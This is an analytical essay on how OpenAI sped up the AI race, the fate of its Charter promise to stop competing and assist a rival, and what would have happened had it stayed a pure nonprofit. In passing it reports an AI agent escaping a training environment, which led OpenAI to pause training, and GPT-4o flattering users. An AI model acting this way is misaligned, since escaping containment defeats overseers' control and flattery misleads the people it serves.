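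ChatGPT then showed that the public wanted such models, gaining an estimated 100 million users in about two months. The New York Times reported that by late December 2022 Google's management had declared a "code red" and was moving staff onto AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Bloomberg later reported that some employees who tested Bard had urged Google not to launch it. In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind.

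Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, welcomed this reaction. When the company added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine that February, chief executive Satya Nadella said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

Google might have been about to launch a chatbot anyway, so Anthropic's behaviour is better evidence of OpenAI's influence. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It launched Claude in March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

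Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI "kicked off the AI arms race" with ChatGPT. OpenAI does not seem to have intended that, since it presented ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect such demand. But it was already responding to competition before ChatGPT intensified it. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had hurried the release partly because they feared a rival's chatbot would come out first.

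Investment rose sharply afterwards, while the compute used to train leading models kept to a trend that was already steep:

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre sales, August to October | $3.8 billion (2022) | $14.5 billion (2023) |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | About $150 billion (2022) | About $230 billion (2024) |
| Yearly growth in compute used to train leading models | About fourfold (2010–2022) | About fivefold (latest estimate) |

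The spending figures include things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but the growth rates of training compute allow a rough estimate of how far the frontier moved. Over four years, fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by 625, compared with 256 at the older fourfold rate. Developers would have needed about 4.6 years to reach 625 at the older rate, so on these figures they are now roughly eight months ahead of the old trend.

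The gap between the two rates may not be real, because they cover different sets of models. But it could also understate ChatGPT's effect. The old trend could continue only if somebody paid for training runs whose cost more than doubled every year, and ChatGPT gave investors a reason to pay. Without ChatGPT, growth might have slowed.

Once several companies had products, each one's release dates put pressure on the others. In February 2025 senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model due out within days could help someone create bioweapons if it lacked the right safeguards. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Anthropic was then hurrying to keep up with competitors who were rushing their own models to market.

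OpenAI feels the same pressure. Altman said in January 2025 that it would bring forward some releases after DeepSeek's success, and that December he declared a "code red" of his own as Google's Gemini 3 gained ground on ChatGPT. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety rules, called the Preparedness Framework, have also let it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

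Former OpenAI leaders also founded several of its competitors. Amodei was its vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for something like a race to build ever more powerful models. OpenAI itself had competed with Google with the help of former Google Brain researchers, including Sutskever and Amodei.

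### Would the race have come anyway?

Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design that GPT-3 and ChatGPT are based on, and published it in June 2017. Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a better one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but did not release either to the general public. LaMDA was fluent enough that in June 2022 a Google engineer publicly argued that it was sentient.

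DeepMind was not far behind OpenAI either. In March 2022 its researchers showed that developers had trained most large models, including GPT-3, on too little data, and that a smaller model trained on more data could do better with the same compute. In September 2022 they described their own chatbot, Sparrow. That month Character.AI, a start-up run by two of LaMDA's developers, opened its chatbots to the public, more than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

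Falling costs would have brought in more competitors. On top of the 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Together, these gains make a given result about 4.2 times cheaper every year (1.49 × 2.8), so a model that cost $10 million to train would cost about $2.4 million a year later and under $600,000 a year after that. Some of the better methods came from OpenAI, so costs would have fallen more slowly without it, but dozens of organisations could still soon have afforded their own GPT-3.

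All this makes it very likely that a public race would have started sometime in the 2020s, but the timing is less certain. When ChatGPT appeared, Google had kept LaMDA from general release for 18 months. In December 2022, Google's leaders told staff that wrong answers from a chatbot would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's, CNBC reported. Google also had a very profitable search business to protect. These were good reasons to keep waiting, but Google overrode them within weeks of ChatGPT's success.

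A delay of a year or two would matter a great deal if AGI is as close as Altman believes, since it would have given safety researchers and governments more time to prepare. They might have used that time less well, though, because much of the best safety research depends on studying capable models.

### Does early release prevent a sudden jump?

OpenAI's leaders argue that releasing AI early and often gives society time to adapt, and that faster progress now prevents a dangerous jump later. In making this defence, they accept much of the charge that OpenAI sped up the race.

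Evidence supports the case for early release. After ChatGPT appeared, governments held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and European lawmakers added specific duties for models like the one behind ChatGPT to their AI law. Public use also exposes failures that laboratory tests miss, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery. In August 2026 Altman said that a billion people's use of ChatGPT had shown it was right to learn from real deployment and accident reports, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026).

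In the same interview, however, Altman admitted underestimating the inertia of companies and people. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, he expected it to transform the software industry quickly. Three years later he was still opening emails and copying and pasting by hand, although he could have used OpenAI's agent, Codex. If people adapt this slowly, frequent releases will not help them much unless developers also leave more time between large advances. Altman wrote in his April principles that society and technology develop together and "that requires time". After the Hugging Face break-in, he said developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could harden itself (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

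Gradual release also works only if the public sees models close to the best ones that exist. In September 2026, five days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. Altman had not expected such an advance so soon, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). That same month, *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (Allen, 2026) reported his warning that far more capable models were coming soon. In December 2024 he had predicted that AGI would "matter much less" than most people thought and that a long period of continued development would separate it from superintelligence, as Heath reported in The Verge. By OpenAI's own account, then, gradual release has not prevented large surprises.

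The argument about a later jump depends on what researchers call a compute overhang. If developers stopped improving their models for five years while chip makers kept raising performance per dollar by 49% a year, the same money would then buy about seven times as much computing power (1.49⁵), and any developer that restarted could leap ahead in a single step. Altman wrote in February 2023 that reaching AGI sooner would be safer because less unused compute would have built up by then.

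This reasoning holds only if the supply of chips grows at about the same speed whatever AI developers do. That was plausible in 2020, when Nvidia earned more from video gaming than from data centres. It no longer is, because demand from AI developers now accounts for most of the growth. OpenAI has done as much as anyone to increase that demand, and its plan to spend $856 billion by 2030 would greatly increase the world's stock of chips.

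According to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, Altman has since said that early in 2025 OpenAI feared its revenue would not keep up with the compute it was buying, so it expanded into consumer apps and media partly to use the chips. A company worried about an overhang would have bought fewer chips. By helping to pay for so many, OpenAI has made the potential jump in AI capabilities after any future pause larger than it would have been in 2022.

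A more modest version of OpenAI's argument still holds. People probably cope better with models they have used than with secret ones, which is a reason to release existing models but not to build stronger ones faster.

### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI made a commitment in its Charter in response to the danger of a race. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but it suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

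The promise addresses what Axios calls the labs' prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all of them might prefer that everyone slow down. OpenAI could stop competing and join the leader without waiting for the other labs to agree. The leader would then have one fewer competitor and could take more care.

OpenAI has never said that a rival has met the conditions. The wording makes that easy to avoid:

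- **The rival must be first.** OpenAI has usually regarded itself as ahead or level. In September 2026 it said that Astra had overtaken Anthropic's models, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*.
- **AGI has no agreed test.** Altman told Fortune that people define AGI very differently and that too much of the argument over whether it has arrived is "pedantic". Brockman greeted Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". If OpenAI decides that it has already built AGI, no rival can get there first and the promise lapses.
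- **OpenAI is the judge.** The Charter gives nobody else the task of deciding whether a project is safety-conscious or shares OpenAI's values.
- **The rival must accept.** A case-by-case agreement needs two willing parties, and a competitor may not want OpenAI's help.

The restructuring agreements give the promise some outside support. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the group Not For Private Gain concluded that the promise would bind the company legally only if OpenAI put it in its certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI has not done. In November 2025 the group asked OpenAI to disclose how it would carry out the promise. OpenAI does not appear to have published a plan.

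Altman then left the promise out of his April 2026 principles. The Charter remains in force, so Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, went too far in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But Altman's other writing suggests that he has lost faith in the idea. In a blog post that month, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and wrote that the answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody had the ring.

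Anyone who believes this would hesitate to hand OpenAI's researchers and chips to a single rival. This is a serious argument for abandoning the promise, and the Charter warns against concentrating power. But Altman has not made that argument openly, though he said he would be open about changes of principle.

### What the promise would require now

In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its index of model ability and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, Anthropic, whose models are roughly equal to OpenAI's, must have a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years, which meets the Charter's suggested test of probability.

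OpenAI could still reply that Anthropic is not going to build AGI first, because the index covers only released models and OpenAI may have better ones in private. Read literally, the promise would then require nothing of OpenAI. But the lead seems to have changed twice in three months, and it makes little sense for such an important duty to depend on which company is a few weeks ahead.

The promise was meant to prevent a race that left no time for safety, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, believes this danger has arrived. He wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026).

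Anthropic is less clearly the kind of project the Charter describes. One point in its favour is that in February 2026 it refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models. The government responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk and ordering federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February. OpenAI said that its contract also contained limits, and the Charter did not forbid it to bid. Still, it took business from a rival that had just suffered heavy consequences for acting on a principle, which is hard to reconcile with a readiness to assist a rival.

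On the other side, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI could fairly conclude that no project yet deserves its full support.

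Even if Anthropic qualified, fully merging the two companies' efforts would raise antitrust problems and concentrate power, while Google, SpaceX and the Chinese developers continued their own work. The Charter's wording also allows smaller steps. OpenAI could say whether it thinks Anthropic qualifies and why, agree with Anthropic in advance on when either company would stop competing, and offer safety methods or compute in the meantime. Publishing its own assessment would take almost no effort, and the fact that OpenAI hasn't done so suggests that the promise no longer guides its decisions.

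OpenAI has instead moved towards restraint that would apply to everyone. In June 2026 it argued that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July Pachocki was among more than 1,200 employees of leading developers who asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if necessary (Fortune, 2026). In a September interview, Altman hinted at a pact with rivals (Oreskovic, 2026).

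On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The proposal differs from the 2018 promise in almost every respect:

| | Stop-and-assist, 2018 | Shared limits, November 2026 |
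|---|---|---|
| Who must hold back? | OpenAI alone | Every frontier developer |
| What triggers it? | A responsible rival is close to AGI first | A model reaches an agreed level of ability |
| What must OpenAI do? | Stop competing and help the rival | Show that it has enough safeguards before going further |
| Who checks? | OpenAI judges, then negotiates | Not stated |

The change can be defended as adaptation. In 2018 OpenAI could imagine one project pulling ahead, but at least five developers now have enormous computing power. A promise to help one of them would leave the others racing, while shared limits could slow them all.

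But they may never take effect. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in September because "the Chinese won't pause". Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. A commitment to slow down if everyone else does requires nothing of OpenAI until everyone else agrees, whereas keeping its 2018 promise could have meant losing the race.

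OpenAI has shown that it can slow down on its own. After an agent escaped from a training environment in September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". That pause is better evidence of restraint than the November proposal, in which Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

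## What would have happened had OpenAI stayed a pure nonprofit?

A purely nonprofit OpenAI would probably have survived as a respected laboratory, but it would have fallen behind the frontier in about 2021 or 2022 and lost many of its best-known researchers to companies. The AI race would probably have started somewhat later. This strengthens OpenAI's case for taking investors' money in 2019, but it does much less to justify the 2025 restructuring, because by then OpenAI could have kept its capped-profit structure without going back to relying on donations.

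### How to reason about a history that did not happen

Nobody can observe what would have happened had OpenAI stayed a pure nonprofit, but some claims about it are better than others. *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) sets out rules for judging such claims. A good counterfactual changes a clearly specified event, keeps the rest of history as close as possible to what happened, and fits the evidence from similar cases.

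The natural starting point for this counterfactual is early 2019, when OpenAI had about 100 employees, enough money for roughly two years and no investors. In this scenario, its board declines in March to create the for-profit arm, so Microsoft has nothing to invest in that July. GPT-2, the Charter, the donors and Google's resources are unchanged. An earlier starting point would bring in the founders' quarrel with Musk, and by 2023 OpenAI had already taken billions of dollars from investors.

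Because this counterfactual changes so little, critics can't assume that donors would have started tripling their gifts every year, and defenders can't assume that a smaller OpenAI would have had no influence.

Existing nonprofit laboratories suggest how OpenAI might have fared as one, but they probably make its prospects look worse than they were. They have all had to compete in a market that OpenAI helped create, where companies offer researchers enormous salaries and computing budgets. A nonprofit OpenAI would have faced weaker competition for its first few years.

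### Four branches from 2019

| Branch | What must be true | Effect on safety | Effect on pace | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small laboratory that loses staff to Google | Donations level off, and researchers prefer more compute to a charity's mission | Useful research, but little say over the strongest models | Somewhat slower, until a company releases a popular chatbot | OpenAI's defenders |
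| A research and policy body that tests others' models | Developers give it access, or the law makes them | Independent checks by people with nothing to sell | Small, unless a bad result delays a release | Critics who think influence doesn't require a frontier model |
| A publicly funded or international laboratory | Governments pay billions years before ChatGPT | More public accountability, but also political pressure | Slower at first, with a risk of a race between states | Critics who want public control of AI |
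| Absorption by a large company | Money runs out and the staff move together | Depends on the parent company | About as fast as what happened | Defenders, who say OpenAI avoided it |

If OpenAI had stayed a pure nonprofit, it would have looked much like the real OpenAI until about 2021, because donors could probably have paid for GPT-3. The cloud company Lambda estimated in 2020 that GPT-3's training run would cost at least $4.6 million. In 2024, OpenAI's total research compute cost about ten times as much as its final training runs. If that ratio also held for GPT-3, the project needed about $46 million of compute, slightly less than the nonprofit's total spending in 2018. Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so at the same ratio the project would have needed over $1 billion.

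The ratio may have been lower in 2020, and Microsoft provided the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. Still, the estimate suggests that a nonprofit OpenAI could have shown that scaling worked and then been unable to afford the next step. Its board would therefore have faced the 2019 decision again, with more valuable technology and staff who wanted to continue. OpenAI would have had to turn investors away repeatedly to stay a pure nonprofit.

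### Would the researchers have stayed?

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, is the best evidence for the first branch. It has about 200 staff, and people have downloaded its models and other releases more than 33 million times, according to GeekWire. It still practises the openness that OpenAI gave up. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) announced a family of language models that anyone can trace back to their training data.

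In March 2026 Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left because he wanted to work at the frontier. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reports that within weeks Microsoft had hired Farhadi, along with Ai2's chief operating officer and two of its leading model researchers.

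Ai2's main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation created on Allen's instructions, was also replacing general annual funding with grants for particular proposals. People familiar with the matter expected it to favour practical uses of AI over building models. In November Google gave Ai2 about $5 million, plus cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into a tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). The work is worthwhile, but it shows how a nonprofit's research can follow its donors' interests, much as a company's follows its investors'.

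Ai2 is still active, and it released new models, research agents and training tools at the end of November. It also has a five-year, $152 million project with Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation to build open models for scientists. That comes to about $30 million a year, less than OpenAI spends on compute in six hours.

Defenders of OpenAI can fairly cite Ai2 as an example of what OpenAI avoided. But Ai2 lost these people to Microsoft after twelve years, and Microsoft was hiring partly to reduce its dependence on OpenAI. If OpenAI had never become a company, Microsoft might not have needed to hire them.

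OpenAI's nonprofit status also helped it recruit. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, told Obsolete that the founders' emails showed this was the main benefit of being a nonprofit. As a charity, OpenAI could also pay at least a few people well. It paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. The first branch is therefore likely in the long run, but the mass departure for Google that defenders describe might have taken years.

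### Influence without a frontier model

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to build an open version of GPT-3. Using donated computing power, they released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. It had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute in 2023, with about 20 full-time staff, and focused on studying models rather than matching the largest ones.

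EleutherAI has had more influence than its size suggests. Researchers across the industry use its software to test language models. In 2025 its researchers and Britain's AI Security Institute showed that removing material on dangerous biology from a model's training data made it much harder to teach it to the model later. They used models with about 7 billion parameters, which a small laboratory can afford. But EleutherAI could not make any company adopt the method.

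The British institute is better evidence that a nonprofit OpenAI could have afforded to test other developers' models. The institute, a government body with a budget of about £66 million a year, tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release in 2024. OpenAI could have done similar work for about what it was already spending, and it would have had more experience of building models than any other tester. But it would have needed the developers' permission. Google had little reason in 2019 to let a former competitor inspect its systems, and governments took little interest in such tests until ChatGPT alarmed them.

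LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in June 2025, combines safety research with public funding. It is building what it calls Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions without goals of its own and could monitor AI agents. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reports that donors first gave it about US$30 million and that the Gates Foundation later added a major grant. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) gives the initial sum as $40 million, probably the same amount in Canadian dollars.

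In February 2026, Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Seven months later they gave it C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). That is several times what its donors first gave, so governments can move quickly once they are worried. But it is only about as much as the Chinese developer Z.ai spent on research compute in a year.

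LawZero says it became a nonprofit to avoid pressure from markets and governments. Much of its money now comes from two governments, and Canada's AI minister wants the next generation of AI built "on Canadian terms". The organisation's results so far are mostly theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for arguing that such a system would be safe. It is too early to know whether developers will use the system or whether it will work on the strongest models.

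A publicly funded OpenAI was much less likely in 2019. The US government was seeking just under $1 billion for all its non-defence AI research in the following fiscal year, spread over many agencies. *Is Another AI Possible* (Rahman, 2025) reports that even in 2024 private companies invested $109.1 billion in AI, compared with $5.3 billion of public spending. More than 1,000 researchers built BLOOM, an open model about as large as GPT-3, with the help of a French public supercomputer, but it appeared in July 2022, two years after GPT-3. This scenario also requires governments to have recognised AI's importance in 2019, when most did so only after ChatGPT, so it breaks the rule that a counterfactual should change as little as possible.

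### What happened to DeepMind inside Google

A larger company might have absorbed OpenAI, as happened to DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. DeepMind's founders reportedly secured a promise that Google would not use their technology for weapons, and they spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year, and in February 2025 it dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

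In return, DeepMind got money that no donor was offering. It lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. That support helped produce AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and DeepMind published more than 200 million of AlphaFold's predictions for free. The public can therefore benefit a great deal from a laboratory inside a large company, but DeepMind's founders depended on Google and had no legal right to independence, so they could not keep it.

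OpenAI could not have been bought in quite the same way, because a charity's assets must continue to serve its purpose. But a company could have hired its staff, as Microsoft hired Ai2's leaders and offered to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023. Musk's plan to make OpenAI part of Tesla shows that there was a real possibility of a company absorbing it.

Some critics think OpenAI was absorbed anyway. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* says OpenAI has been a "Microsoft satellite" since 2019, and AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* traces such partnerships to developers' need for compute. The description fits OpenAI's first years with Microsoft better than it fits 2026, when OpenAI buys compute from several companies and Microsoft is building its own frontier models. Taking investors' money helped OpenAI avoid DeepMind's position, but it became dependent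 on a wider group of companies.

### What Anthropic's founders chose

Anthropic is the strongest evidence that a frontier developer needs investors. Its founders had worked at OpenAI, cared about safety and could choose any legal form when they started the company in 2021. They chose a public benefit corporation and raised $124 million in their first funding round. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion. In November it closed a public sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

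Common Wealth oversimplifies when it says OpenAI's change of structure in 2019 led these researchers to leave. They left more than a year and a half later, and Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself and that the disagreement was about how to do such things. The researchers therefore still agreed with OpenAI's leaders about needing capital, even though they distrusted them.

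But Anthropic's founders entered a race in which OpenAI already had Microsoft's money, so their choice is weaker evidence of what was necessary in 2019. Their choice also weakens the claim that OpenAI itself had to stay at the frontier, because if OpenAI had remained small, the same people might still have left to start a company, and Google would have had a safety-minded competitor anyway.

Anthropic also shows that a company can raise enormous sums without giving investors control. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character.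 He had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has explicit power to halt a release, so OpenAI's structure looks stronger on paper in that respect.

Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Associated Press, 2026) cites experts who say the company has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test will come when public benefit "becomes costly".

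### Does structure matter?

On the day Anthropic went public, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published a study of that question, *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026). Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, an ordinary corporation. All three say they work for humanity's benefit, but Lévesque concludes that they "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any conflict in favour of financial interest.

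If that is right, OpenAI's structure hardly affects its conduct, despite the long argument over it. Some of the history supports this view. Google, a for-profit company, was more cautious about releasing a chatbot than OpenAI was under a nonprofit's control, though Google also had a search business to protect.

However, the word "any" goes too far. Anthropic suffered for refusing the US military unrestricted use of its models, and OpenAI accepted some disadvantage when it slowed its Astra model in August 2026. Neither case proves that legal structure made the difference, since leaders' beliefs or fear of a scandal could explain both. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), a summary published two weeks before the full study, made the narrower claim that structure "alone" does not make companies keep their promises. It also predicts that stock market listings will weaken the incentive to put mission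 first but give shareholders and securities regulators new ways to hold companies to their promises. That prediction would make little sense if legal rules had no effect.

The comparison also includes no developer that refused investors' money. Google pays for AI from its profits, OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors, and all three compete for the same customers. The study therefore supports the view that structure matters little once a company needs tens of billions of dollars. It cannot show that a pure nonprofit would have behaved the same way, and the experience of Ai2 and EleutherAI suggests that one would have behaved differently but had much less power.

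If commercial pressure overwhelms every structure, OpenAI's defenders might say that the nonprofit lost little of practical value in 2025. But it would also follow, in support of OpenAI's critics, that the decisive step was taking investors' money in 2019 and that the safeguards Altman described to Congress were never likely to hold.

Investors evidently thought OpenAI's structure mattered, since they made much of their funding conditional on changing it. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, Fried (2026) gives shareholders of both companies the warning he and Reiter drew from Ben & Jerry's, so he also thinks structure matters.

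### A company that kept its caps

Comparing today's OpenAI with a pure nonprofit makes the restructuring look better than it should, because OpenAI had a third option. It could have kept the capped-profit structure of 2019, with the nonprofit in full control. In that scenario, history would diverge in October 2024, with OpenAI either refusing to promise investors a conversion or accepting their money and then declining to convert.

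The second choice, keeping the caps, could have cost OpenAI roughly $28 billion. Obsolete reported that if OpenAI did not convert by October 2026, investors could reclaim their $6.6 billion with 10% interest, or about $8 billion after two years. OpenAI would also have lost $20 billion of its next round. The total is about 60% of the cash it expects to burn in 2026, so OpenAI would have had to make large cuts unless other investors had stepped in.

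Staying a pure nonprofit would not necessarily have forced OpenAI out of frontier AI development, at least at first. Its 2025 revenue would have covered spending on Anthropic's scale, though it would probably have had to limit free use of ChatGPT. This would have been harder by 2026 because costs had grown so much. Even then, Anthropic's revenue covered most of its costs. In the first nine months of the year, it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, according to prospectus figures cited by Lévesque. Anthropic still raised far more money from investors to expand.

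OpenAI could also have offered higher caps. It was worth $157 billion in October 2024 and $1.25 trillion two years later, so investors in that round have gained at most about eightfold. A tenfold cap would not yet have reduced their returns, but it would still have made the shares less attractive, since people buy into such a company partly for the small chance of a much larger gain.

The defenders' best answer is that investors had other choices by 2024. Few comparable companies were seeking money in 2019, but five years later an investor who disliked OpenAI's caps on returns could buy uncapped shares in Anthropic or xAI. If enough investors had done so, OpenAI might have fallen behind developers that no charity controlled. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many would have left.

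On safety, the middle option would have kept the nonprofit's authority over AGI and its duty to put the mission first in every decision. A former employee told Obsolete that the nonprofit was like a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology that controlled the Manhattan Project in 1943, and asked what price could justify selling that control. The comparison is a persuasive argument for the value of control, but it assumes the charity could use it, which OpenAI's board could not do in November 2023.

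The middle option also explains why people judge the final settlement so differently. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. The attorneys general won much more than those proposals offered, but they still accepted a loss relative to the structure OpenAI already had, and OpenAI has not shown that the loss was necessary.
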